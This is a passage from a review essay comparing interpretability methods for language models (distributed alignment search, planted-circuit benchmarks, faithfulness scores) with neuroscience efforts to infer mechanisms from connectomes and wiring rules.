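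|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction was an "interpretability illusion" because most of its effect depended on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in this MLP block also cannot affect the output by themselves, so illusory directions are easy to find. They accepted the residual-stream direction, which further experiments supported, and recommended searching the residual stream. They also showed that some edits to a model's stored facts can work through dormant pathways, which may explain why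 these edits succeed even in layers that don't contain the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which several of them had developed. They mainly objected that the test for an illusion also rejects h₃, the neuron that actually carries the signal in the toy network. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the h₃ direction has a disconnected part too. Without this part, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They argued that activations in real networks generally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, and that this is not an illusion.

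Wu and colleagues also considered an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift in preference still matters, because several components with similar effects could together change the answer. The two teams hardly disagreed about the measurements. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block.

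The objection to the test is sound, because removing the disconnected part can weaken a genuine direction. But it doesn't explain why, in the first two rows of the table, replacing the whole MLP activation moved the model slightly the wrong way while replacing one direction within it moved the model almost halfway to the other name.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that this kind of discrepancy is common. They proved that the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If replacing the whole activation shifts the output by 1 and replacing one direction shifts it by 3, replacing everything else must shift it by about −2. DAS normally rewards larger effects, so it tends to find directions whose effects the rest of the activation counteracts.

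In six small language models, the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. In the last state before the output, its effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large. Training DAS to match the whole activation's effect, instead of maximising the effect, reduced the typical difference to 3%. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective rather than the network.

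The excess usually remained on new test examples, although it often disappeared when their sentence structure also changed. By this standard, the score for the residual-stream direction that both teams accepted was also inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole stream. The direction may still represent the order of the names, but its higher score is not evidence that it isolates this variable especially well. One alternative is to choose directions without reference to their effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into parts that depend on one another as little as possible before intervening on them.

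DAS can also exploit a hidden pathway when one exists. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models extra pathways that were inactive on every test prompt. They then trained DAS to change the pronoun in sentences about men and women. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the added pathway. In GPT-2 small, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly 100% to under 5%.

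In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, except with a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% did on a grammar task. These results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary uses of DAS, but the check almost never detected the fourth kind of added pathway, in which each neuron stayed within its normal range but their combination was unusual.

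### Features that exist only in the map

Linear maps can also join two unrelated directions that the model does use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) proposed an absurd algorithm in which the subject's gender determines the number of the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, yet interventions using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made it behave as though it did. The map connected a direction that separates men from women with one that makes a plural verb more likely.

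The team then looked for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. They had not found it using rotations, but they did with the more flexible map. Ablating the two dimensions the map used only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions to add, though other components might have compensated. A stronger reason to doubt the result is that a map could also link the carry signal to changes in the answer other than 10, which would make no sense in addition. The model may well use a carry, but this test would also have supported wrong algorithms.

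The team proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output strongly enough. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Requiring the map to be linear therefore excludes many false alignments, but not all. Plotting the two directions is a useful check. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also steered the verb, while in the absurd example the two directions were perpendicular.

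### Two ways to compute a carry

Interventions can still show things that recordings cannot. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that an explanation should identify what makes a difference to the outcome and predict what would happen if things were different. If intervening on the activations selected by a map fixed in advance produces the predicted answer, those activations can at least control the answer in the way the algorithm requires.

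But many algorithms and maps can make the same predictions. In the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues, several alignments passed every interchange test. Even with the correct map, a perfect score for one variable does not show how the network computes it. For example, a network could find the carry in 38 + 47 by checking whether 8 + 7 exceeds 9, or by checking whether the last digit of the answer, 5, is smaller than 8. The two methods agree for every sum, so swapping the carry cannot distinguish them.

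Swapping the last digit of the answer can distinguish the two methods. If we replace it with the 9 from 21 + 18 = 39, the first method still carries and gives 89. The second method drops the carry, because 9 is not smaller than 8, and gives 79. The researcher would have to find where the network represents the last digit without using this test, because a map trained to produce 79 might do so whichever method the network uses.

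## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known in advance

When an intervention suggests how a network computes a carry in addition, researchers have no known answer to compare the result with. They can instead test the method on a system whose mechanism they already know. If the method gets that mechanism wrong, its results on brains and language models deserve less trust.

### Model recovery

Modellers call this kind of check model recovery. Suppose two wiring rules, A and B, compete to explain a brain network. The researcher grows 100 artificial networks with each rule, fits both rules to all 200, and counts how often each rule fits better. Here are some invented results:

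| Rule that grew the network | A fits better | B fits better |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 |
| B | 5 | 95 |

B often fits better even on networks generated by A, perhaps because B is more flexible. If A fits the real brain better, that is strong evidence for A, because A fits better 12 times as often on its own networks as on B's. A better fit by B is much weaker evidence for B, because the corresponding ratio is only 2.4. The researcher could not have learned this from the real brain alone. The artificial networks must also resemble the real data in size and noise, since a method may recover a rule from large, clean networks but fail on small, noisy ones.

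### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They had its complete wiring diagram and a simulation of all 3,510 transistors. They used three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and treated a transistor switching on as a neuron firing.

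They first damaged one transistor at a time, by fixing it in the "on" state, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Damage to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. These 186 perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

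The other methods also found real patterns, but these revealed little about how the chip works:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the screen | A few respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
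| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | The registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which collects results. In Pitfall, there is no influence in the other direction | Each influences the other |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | These signals are real, but they don't explain the processing |

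Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's. The six components succeeded partly because of selection. Jonas and Kording chose six because that number was easiest to interpret, then compared the components with 25 known signals and reported the clearest matches.

The researchers already had every connection and every switch, so more data would not have helped. But they judged the methods by a demanding standard, an engineer's account of the chip's modules and how each turns inputs into outputs. They did not measure how often a method chooses correctly between rival explanations. They also point out that someone who already knew processors contain adders could have searched for one, and that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. The study is therefore better evidence about discovering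 an explanation from scratch than about testing a proposed one.

### Known networks in place of the brain

*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested how well standard methods perform an easier task, choosing from a list of candidates. Image-recognition networks with very different designs predict recordings from the macaque visual cortex almost equally well. In three of the four brain areas compared, the standard deviation of their scores was below 0.03. Either the designs are equally good models of the brain or the score cannot distinguish between them.

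Han and colleagues replaced the brain with networks whose designs they knew. They used six designs: three convolutional networks (which apply the same local filters across an image), a recurrent network, a transformer, and an MLP-Mixer. Each design served in turn as the target, and all six were candidate models of it. The correct candidate usually had the same design as the target but had started training from different random weights. The team recorded 3,000 units per layer, without noise, while the networks viewed 3,200 images of objects. This is far better data than neuroscientists get from a brain.

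Linear prediction identified the right design for most layers but the wrong one for several layers of three networks. For example, it sometimes matched ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, to the recurrent network CORnet-S. A neuroscientist who got that result from a brain area might have concluded that the area relies on feedback. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure closely related to RSA, gave the correct design the highest score for every target, although some wrong designs scored nearly as high. Recording every unit widened the gap.

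Pictures of objects and natural scenes separated the designs better than images of texture and noise, which neuroscientists often use to study early visual areas. This may be partly because there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 in each of the other sets.

No candidate will match the brain exactly, so the team also ran a test without the correct design on the list. They asked whether 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers would at least reveal which family the target belonged to. This table shows how many layers had no significant difference between the families' average scores:

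| Target | Layers included | No difference on CKA | No difference on linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

The averages usually differed, but the scores of individual networks overlapped in almost every layer. A study with one network from each family could easily pick the wrong family.

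Looking for a higher brain score may not identify the right model either. AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks, predicted the brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, so even the right model might not score higher. Han and colleagues suggest designing stimuli to which the candidate models should respond differently. For instance, a network with only local connections should not respond to an interaction between two distant parts of an image.

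In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), new stimuli also exposed wrong models of a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit was known. An automated search found models that predicted activity very accurately for familiar kinds of stimulus but failed for others. Adding known facts about the circuit's structure to the search made it possible to recover the mechanism.

### Planting an algorithm in a transformer

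Interpretability researchers can write the mechanism themselves. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a program that compiles readable code into the weights of a transformer. The compiled transformer does exactly what the code specifies, but it looks very different from a trained network because most of its weights and activations are zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic versions of compiled transformers. They assigned each step of a compiled program to particular attention heads or MLP blocks in a new transformer, then trained it to produce the correct outputs. During training they also ran interchange interventions on both networks, replacing a component's activation with its activation on another input. After an intervention on an assigned component, the new transformer's output had to match the compiled transformer's output after the corresponding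 intervention, while interventions on unassigned components had to leave the output unchanged. Without this last requirement, components outside the intended circuit contributed to the output.

The collection contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Their weights are distributed much as in ordinary trained networks. However, setting components outside the planted circuits to zero can still change the answer, so the circuits are not perfectly isolated.

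Researchers score a search method by checking whether it ranks the circuit's edges above the rest. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average. A method with a high score can still make many errors, because most edges are outside the circuit. If a network has 260 edges and 20 are in the circuit, an AUROC of 0.95 means that, on average, 12 outside edges rank above each circuit edge.

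### Which methods recover planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their models. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, did significantly better than three of the others, including both versions of a method that trains on-off switches. It did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients averaged over several steps. Earlier tests, which relied largely on circuits people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and the switch-training method.

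The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, covers larger models, but it includes only one planted circuit, again for indirect object identification. For ordinary language models it measures faithfulness. One of its scores, CMD, takes circuits of many sizes and measures how far their preference for the correct answer is from the full model's. Zero is best. The table compares recovery of the planted circuit with CMD on the same task in GPT-2 small:

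| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Testing every edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate (EAP), signals from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate (EAP), average signals | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Trained switches | 0.74 | 0.03 |

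Testing every edge exactly was the most faithful method on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method is slow, so they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together. The two results come from different networks, so the contrast doesn't prove that faithfulness is misleading. Small differences in AUROC also mean little because there is only one planted circuit.

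Later work on the benchmark has mostly aimed to improve faithfulness. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report gains from combining several methods and from discarding edges with unstable effects, but they give no scores for the new methods on planted circuits. Arora and colleagues had the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1, which has no planted circuit.

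In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) report the newest recovery scores. They trained a graph neural network on 25 transformers with known circuits and tested it on 16 others, where its median AUROC was 0.946. The AUROC was below about 0.84 for a quarter of the test cases. They also adapted an existing method that needs no known circuits for training, and its median was 0.950. They describe both methods as competitive with older ones, which they reran on the same cases, but do not claim that either is the best.

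Several methods can largely recover planted circuits in small transformers. A recovered circuit shows where the computation happens, but an explanation must also state what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) provides a test of the latter, with descriptions of the roles of 163 components in 84 planted circuits.

### Failures that belong to the score

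A method can find a good circuit and still be ranked below a method that found a worse one, because the score used to compare them is poor. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how closely each circuit matched the model's probabilities for possible answers, then checked how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. On four tasks in ordinary language models, the circuit with higher faithfulness matched the model's answers less often in 13–24% of pairs, depending on the search method. The average difference in those pairs was only one or two percentage points, and some disagreement is expected because the two scores measure different things.

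The choice of ablation can make the problem much worse. Geng and colleagues made variants of a published circuit for completing a range of years by swapping some of its edges for others. When they replaced signals from outside the circuit with those from other prompts, faithfulness favoured the worse variant in 4% of pairs. When they used zeros instead, it did so in 53%, and the average loss was about 26 points.

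The researchers attribute these ranking errors to the unusual signals a circuit receives when they disable everything around it. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, including on new prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result shows that the replaced signals can cause the error, but not that researchers would know in advance which signals to restore.

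"Worse" in this study refers to behaviour, not to overlap with a planted circuit. On one InterpBench task, the planted circuit gave the model's answer 97.8% of the time, while EAP-IG found 30 different circuits of the same size that averaged 100%. None of them can be the planted circuit, although they may share its most important edges. Matching the model's answers perfectly therefore did not identify the mechanism, even in a network built to contain it.

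Which of two methods ranks higher can also depend on the score. The benchmark's other faithfulness score, CPR, rewards circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, while CMD penalises them. The method described in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) led the benchmark's leaderboard when the paper appeared. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares it with a new method on 12 combinations of model and task. The earlier method does better on CPR, mostly because its circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, but the new method does far better on CMD.

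Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting overlap between features instead of learning them. The standard autoencoders in this benchmark have only 4,096 features, so they cannot match every planted feature one to one. Researchers also have to decide what counts as recovering a feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses one measure for whether a feature points in the right direction and another for whether it is active at the right times. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the best number of active features depends on which of these two criteria is used.

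### Planted and learned mechanisms

Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that fails on small, simple models will not succeed on large ones. But planting a mechanism in a network can create other difficulties. They found very small gradients in their models, perhaps because they had trained them until every intervention gave the right result. This may explain why some gradient methods did badly, and those methods could work better on ordinary networks.

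Success on these tests may be equally hard to transfer. Each InterpBench model performs one task and is trained so that components outside the circuit barely affect its answer. A language model performs many tasks with the same components and may have several ways of doing each. Tan and colleagues' graph network could also have learned to recognise traces of the planting procedure. When they removed the connections through which it compares related edges, its median AUROC fell only from 0.946 to 0.926, so most of its success came from the properties of individual edges.

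The benchmark also has fewer distinct circuits than models. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others, and one more because it was defective. When they tried to build 30 more programs into models, only eight produced usable models. The programs in the usable models may be the ones that transformers learn most easily.

Success on a short list of candidates is also weak evidence of how a method handles rules that are not on it. One remedy is to include networks grown by a third rule, C, and check whether the method shows that neither A nor B fits well. Another is to search for rules automatically. Betzel and colleagues mention methods that evolve wiring rules instead of choosing from a fixed list, though an evolved rule could be degenerate too.

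### The missing test for wiring rules

Nobody seems to have published a full recovery test for connectome wiring rules. Middendorf and colleagues did something similar for seven other models of network growth, and Boelts and colleagues used simulated data to check their estimates of one rule's exponents. Betzel and Bassett stress the need for cross-validation, but different rules can fit the same new data well. *Combining complex networks and data mining* (2016) suggests validating models by comparing two conditions, such as patients and healthy people. That could show that a rule captures the effects of a disease, but a wrong rule might capture them too.

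A straightforward test would be to grow 40 networks with each of the thirteen standard rules, using realistic exponents, and fit all thirteen rules to every network. At 10,000 simulations per fit, this would take 67.6 million simulated networks, thirteen times the number needed for the 40 main participants in the 2016 study. The results would probably be lopsided, because the other twelve rules include distance alone as a special case and so could also fit networks grown by distance alone.

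Adding the biological rules and the rule that Oldham, Fornito and Ball built on random maps would show how often a biological rule fits best on networks grown with the random-map rule.

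## Where the comparison between wiring rules and learned networks holds and fails

Recovery tests make sense for wiring rules and circuits because researchers defend both with the same argument. They argue that an explanation is probably right because it predicts a pattern, such as the clustering of a brain network or the answers of a language model, and we see that pattern or something very close to it.

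Inferring a mechanism from a pattern works only if no rival explanation would predict the pattern about as well. The comparison holds to the extent that researchers in both fields have found cases where a rival explanation does. A rule built on meaningless random maps fits brain networks as well as the best biological rules do, and circuits that share few edges can reproduce the same behaviour of a single language model.

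But brains and trained networks also differ in ways that affect how seriously AI researchers should take the warning from research on brain wiring that matching a network's statistics well does not reveal its mechanism.

| Difference | Effect on the warning for AI |
|---|---|
| A wiring rule explains how a network formed, while a circuit explains what it computes | Weaker about formation, unchanged about computation |
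| A wiring rule can run as it stands, while an algorithm needs an alignment map | Stronger |
| Researchers can measure and change everything in a trained network | Weaker |
| A wiring rule has to fit many networks, while a circuit belongs to one | Weaker for that network, stronger for others |
| A brain has one developmental history, while a computation may have several true descriptions | Weaker, because rival explanations need not be errors |

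### How a network formed and what it computes

In a learned network, the counterpart of a wiring rule is the training procedure, which consists of the starting weights, the data and the formula that adjusts the weights after each error. Developers choose all of these, so they don't have to infer them from the finished network.

Neuroscientists do have to infer how the brain adjusts its connections, and they can learn little about this from a match in behaviour. Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, used an automated search to find learning rules for simulated networks of spiking neurons. Each network had to respond more strongly to a stimulus it had received many times than to a new one. A rule that changed only the connections among excitatory neurons achieved this, and so did one that changed only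 the connections from inhibitory to excitatory neurons. A network's ability to recognise a familiar stimulus therefore doesn't show which connections have changed. The search found no satisfactory rule for the other two types of connection, although Confavreux and colleagues note that this doesn't prove none exists.

More detailed measurements can distinguish some learning rules. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 networks to process images or sounds, using four learning rules. Two were versions of backpropagation, the standard method in AI, and two were alternatives more plausible for a brain. The team tracked 24 statistics of each layer's weights and activity during training, then trained classifiers to identify the rule from them. The best classifier rarely chose the wrong rule, and it did almost as well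 on network designs it had not encountered. When the classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse the two versions of backpropagation, which differ mainly in the size of their adjustments.

This success depended on following the networks as they learned. Nayebi and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Kunin and colleagues that average activity in the visual cortex of adult monkeys could not distinguish many classes of learning rule, even for a fixed network design. In the new study, measurements spread across training were more useful than the same number taken close together. Noisy measurements of activity from a few hundred units were still informative, but measurements of connection strength had to be very precise.

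Some learning rules are hard to distinguish even then. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) compares supervised learning, in which a network receives the error in its output, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives only a reward. It reports that changes in a simulated network's activity revealed the right rule only when the route by which supervised learning sent errors back differed enough from the neurons' true effect on the output. If the route matches that effect, both rules push the activity in the same direction on average, just as closeness and chemical label produced the same edges among the six nodes.

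AI researchers know how a network was trained, so they don't have to infer how it formed from its statistics. But interpretability researchers mostly ask what a network computes, and the training procedure doesn't tell them that, because one procedure can produce networks that solve the same task in different ways. Likewise, the correct wiring rule for a brain would not explain what the brain does with its wiring.

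### Explanations that need an alignment map

Betzel and Bassett say that, under ideal circumstances, a generative model is like a recipe for building a network, because researchers can change the ingredients and see what happens. They can do this without deciding what any part of the network represents.

A proposed algorithm for a trained network can also be run, but it explains the network only when combined with an alignment map between the two, and either the algorithm or the map can be wrong. A few algorithms can therefore yield many explanations, as they did for the tiny XOR networks, and a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit. Because of this, the warning that a match may not reveal the mechanism is stronger for AI than for connectome models.

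Modellers also need to interpret a wiring rule to draw conclusions about biology, but they can test its formula first. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, need an alignment map before they can run an interchange test. A circuit is more like a wiring rule in this respect, because researchers can test whether it does the task before they say what its parts represent.

### Real wiring with unknown physiology

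Some models of the fruit fly do not need an alignment map, but their mechanisms are still uncertain. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from measured connections among 64 types of cell that help flies see motion. Each of the model's 45,669 neurons corresponds to a neuron in the fly, so nobody has to work out which part of the model represents which cell.

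However, a connectome leaves out some properties the model needs, including how quickly each neuron responds, its resting voltage and the strength of a single synapse. The team assumed that cells of the same type share these properties, which left 734 unknown numbers. They set these by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without using recordings of neural activity.

They trained 50 models in this way. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32 cell types that experiments had shown to prefer either brightening or darkening. But the models disagreed about T4c, a type of cell that responds to upward motion in real flies:

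| T4c cells in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| Have no preferred direction | 5.357 |

These differences are small compared with the error of 5.77 that *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) gives for a model that detects no motion at all. The models that preferred upward motion also worked differently from those that preferred downward motion, because two types of cell that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening. The real wiring and good task performance were therefore not enough to identify the mechanism, though models with lower errors tended to have more realistic cells.

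One more measurement could resolve this disagreement. Lappalainen and colleagues found that selecting the models with the correct direction for T4c also selected the correct preferences for the two inhibitory cell types. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied more generally how much such recordings help. They simulated a network to stand in for a brain and gave a second network the same connections but different neuron properties. After they fitted the second network to the activity of a few neurons in the first, it predicted the activity of the others well above chance, but the predictions failed without the connectome. The number of neurons they had to record depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the network's size.

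Wiring diagrams also predict neural activity better when connections are sparse, because fewer connection strengths are unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues ran simulations with networks that classify handwritten digits, assuming that researchers knew which neurons were connected but not how strongly. The typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but fell to 0.38 when 80% existed. With even rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

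Researchers who study a trained AI network know all its weights, so they don't share fly modellers' uncertainty about parameter values. But they don't know which activations represent which variable, whereas fly modellers know which neuron is which.

### When an unmeasured number reverses the result

Fly researchers often argue that wiring matters by showing that a model with real connections outperforms one with shuffled connections. Liu tested how far such results depend on unmeasured physiology. One test concerned the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that learns to associate odours with reward or punishment. In the model, cells called Kenyon cells responded to odours and sent signals to output neurons. Liu shuffled which Kenyon cell had which output connections, then compared how accurately the two models remembered 60 odours. Seven properties were unknown, and Liu chose their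 values in three ways:

| Choice of unknown values | Advantage of the real wiring in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Values that let the real wiring learn, used for both models | +0.09 |
| The best values for each model | +0.09 |
| The best values for each model within limits from other data | −0.09 |

The result depended mainly on the share of active Kenyon cells that belonged to one subtype, which brain imaging suggests is about 44%. Near that value, the model with real wiring learned adequately with only one of 120 combinations of the other unknown values, while the shuffled model did so with 34% of them. Flies do learn odours, so the model probably omits something important or reads out the signals wrongly, and Liu does not conclude that the fly is badly wired.

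Choosing values because they make the real wiring work also biases the comparison. Liu proved that choosing them by the real model's score favours that model even if wiring makes no difference. To measure the bias, Liu labelled one shuffled network "real" and compared it with others shuffled in the same way. Its spurious advantage averaged between 0.015 and 0.18, depending on the circuit and the type of shuffling.

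Other conclusions did not depend on the choice of physiological values. Keeping reward and punishment signals separate improved learning in all three comparisons. In a model of the circuit that tracks the direction a fly is facing, the real wiring maintained a heading in darkness with 42% of 400 combinations of values, while fully rewired versions never did. Researchers therefore have to vary the unknown values to find out which claims about wiring hold despite the uncertainty about physiology.

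### Interventions that researchers can repeat

A model that matches a network's normal activity may still respond incorrectly when something changes. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests whether networks fitted to brain recordings can predict the effects of optogenetic interventions, in which researchers use light to control the activity of selected neurons. The paper reports that the kind of network most researchers use predicted the effects of new interventions poorly. Some biological constraints improved the predictions, both in simulated data and in recordings from mice.

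Such experiments are difficult in mice and rarely possible in people, and nobody can regrow a human brain under a different wiring rule. With a trained network, researchers can replace an activation, record the effect, restore the original exactly, and repeat this on thousands of inputs. They can also retrain the network from different starting weights. This difference weakens the warning more than any other, because explanations that fit the same outputs often predict different effects of an intervention.

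Full access helps only if researchers choose interventions that distinguish between the rival explanations, and they may still need an alignment map to interpret the results. Unlimited experiments therefore offset only some of the extra ambiguity in interpreting a learned algorithm.

### One network or many

Betzel and Bassett note that researchers often want a wiring rule that reproduces brain networks on average rather than one person's network. Since the rules involve chance, even the true rule would put some edges in different places each time. Modellers can therefore excuse misplaced edges in their artificial networks, but they can also excuse errors that come from a wrong rule in the same way.

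A circuit belongs to a network with fixed weights, and on any given prompt it either gives the network's answer or does not. Researchers can therefore test a circuit much more strictly than a wiring rule, although they lose some of this advantage when they average its faithfulness over many prompts.

Comparing individual edges can also be misleading. Betzel and Bassett give the example of nodes arranged in a ring and joined to their neighbours. Adding a few random shortcuts leaves nearly all the edges unchanged but greatly shortens the routes across the network. An artificial network without the shortcuts would get almost every edge right and still be a poor model of communication. Likewise, a circuit could contain nearly all the right edges but lack the few that most affect the output.

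An explanation of one network may not apply to others. If Lappalainen and colleagues had trained only one model, its T4c cells might have preferred downward motion, and the researchers might have mistaken that for a consequence of the wiring. Real flies vary less in this respect, since their T4c cells consistently prefer upward motion. Two AI models trained in the same way can differ more than two flies do, so researchers should not assume that an explanation of one is true of the other. The explanation does apply to every exact copy of the same model, which is often what matters for a system that many people use.

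### Different weights with the same function

Some networks have different weights but work in the same way. Consider two neurons that together compute the absolute value of a number x:

A = max(0, x)

B = max(0, −x)

output = A + B

If x is 3, A is 3 and B is 0. If x is −3, A is 0 and B is 3. The output is 3 in both cases.

If we swap all the weights of A and B, the neuron in the first position responds to negative numbers and the other to positive ones, but the output is the same for every x. A layer of 128 neurons has more than 10²¹⁵ possible orderings, all of which give the same output. We can also scale up A's incoming weight and scale down its outgoing weight by the same factor without changing the output, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues.

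These changes, called weight symmetries, create harmless degeneracy. One neuron still detects positive numbers and another still detects negative ones. Every intervention on the original network also has an equivalent in the new one, which we can make by changing the corresponding neuron and adjusting for its scale. Counting each set of weights as a separate mechanism would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem.

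A different pair of neurons can compute the same function in another way:

C = max(0, 2x)

D = −x

output = C + D

If x is 3, C is 6 and D is −3, so the output is again 3. Setting C to zero changes the output to −3, whereas setting A to zero in the first network changes it to 0. No exchange or rescaling of A and B can turn the first network into the second. The two networks have different mechanisms, even though their outputs agree for every x.

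Ignoring a symmetry can make two equivalent networks look different. Liu rotated all the connections in the fly vision model by 180 degrees, so that the new network would process a rotated video just as the original processed the normal one. With a readout that reversed the directions, its error would typically be within 0.07 of the original's. But Liu first tested it with the readout trained for the original wiring. In a sample of five models, the typical error rose from 5.25 to 7.01, compared with 5.74 for a network with scrambled connections. The rotated network did worse than the scrambled ones in all 50 models. In the five-model sample, it still did worse after 20,000 steps of retraining.

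Researchers can reduce such errors by matching neurons before they compare weights, or by using measures that ignore scale.

Each brain region has a location, so regions are not interchangeable in the same way. Swapping the connections of two distant regions preserves the degree distribution but can put a hub in the wrong place. Whether two networks count as equivalent therefore depends on what is being explained.

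### One truth or several

If the closeness rule and the label rule fit a brain network equally well, we don't know whether one, both, or neither operated as the network grew. But the brain developed only once, and better evidence could in principle show how.

Two explanations of a computation can both be true. A network may have two pathways that each produce the right answer. If two researchers each find a different one, both are right unless they claim theirs is the only pathway. Explanations can also differ in detail, as when one researcher says that a network carries a 1 when it adds and another describes how particular neurons represent the carry. People who think that every network has exactly one correct explanation can accept both accounts as partial descriptions of it.

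Researchers can tell these cases apart by checking whether the explanations predict different results for the same intervention. In one XOR network, the two readings of neurons P and Q predict different results if someone changes P, so at least one reading is wrong. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, they may describe the same mechanism in different terms. Researchers can never try every intervention, so matching predictions for those tried so far are only provisional evidence that the mechanism is the same.

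A less detailed description can sometimes be more useful. In *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026) simulated circuits that set the rhythm of a four-legged animal's movement. Their neurons had seven types of ion channel, and neurons with very different amounts of each could fire in the same way. Such neurons may respond very differently to the same change, so a fixed adjustment would not reliably switch them to a new rhythm. Fyon and colleagues combined the effects of the channels into three numbers that predict whether a neuron fires steadily, fires in bursts or stays silent. A controller adjusted each neuron towards target values for these numbers. It reliably switched 200 networks from a gallop to a trot, even though the amounts of some channels varied up to fivefold. The same description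 was enough to control all the networks, although it did not specify the exact mix of channels in any of them.

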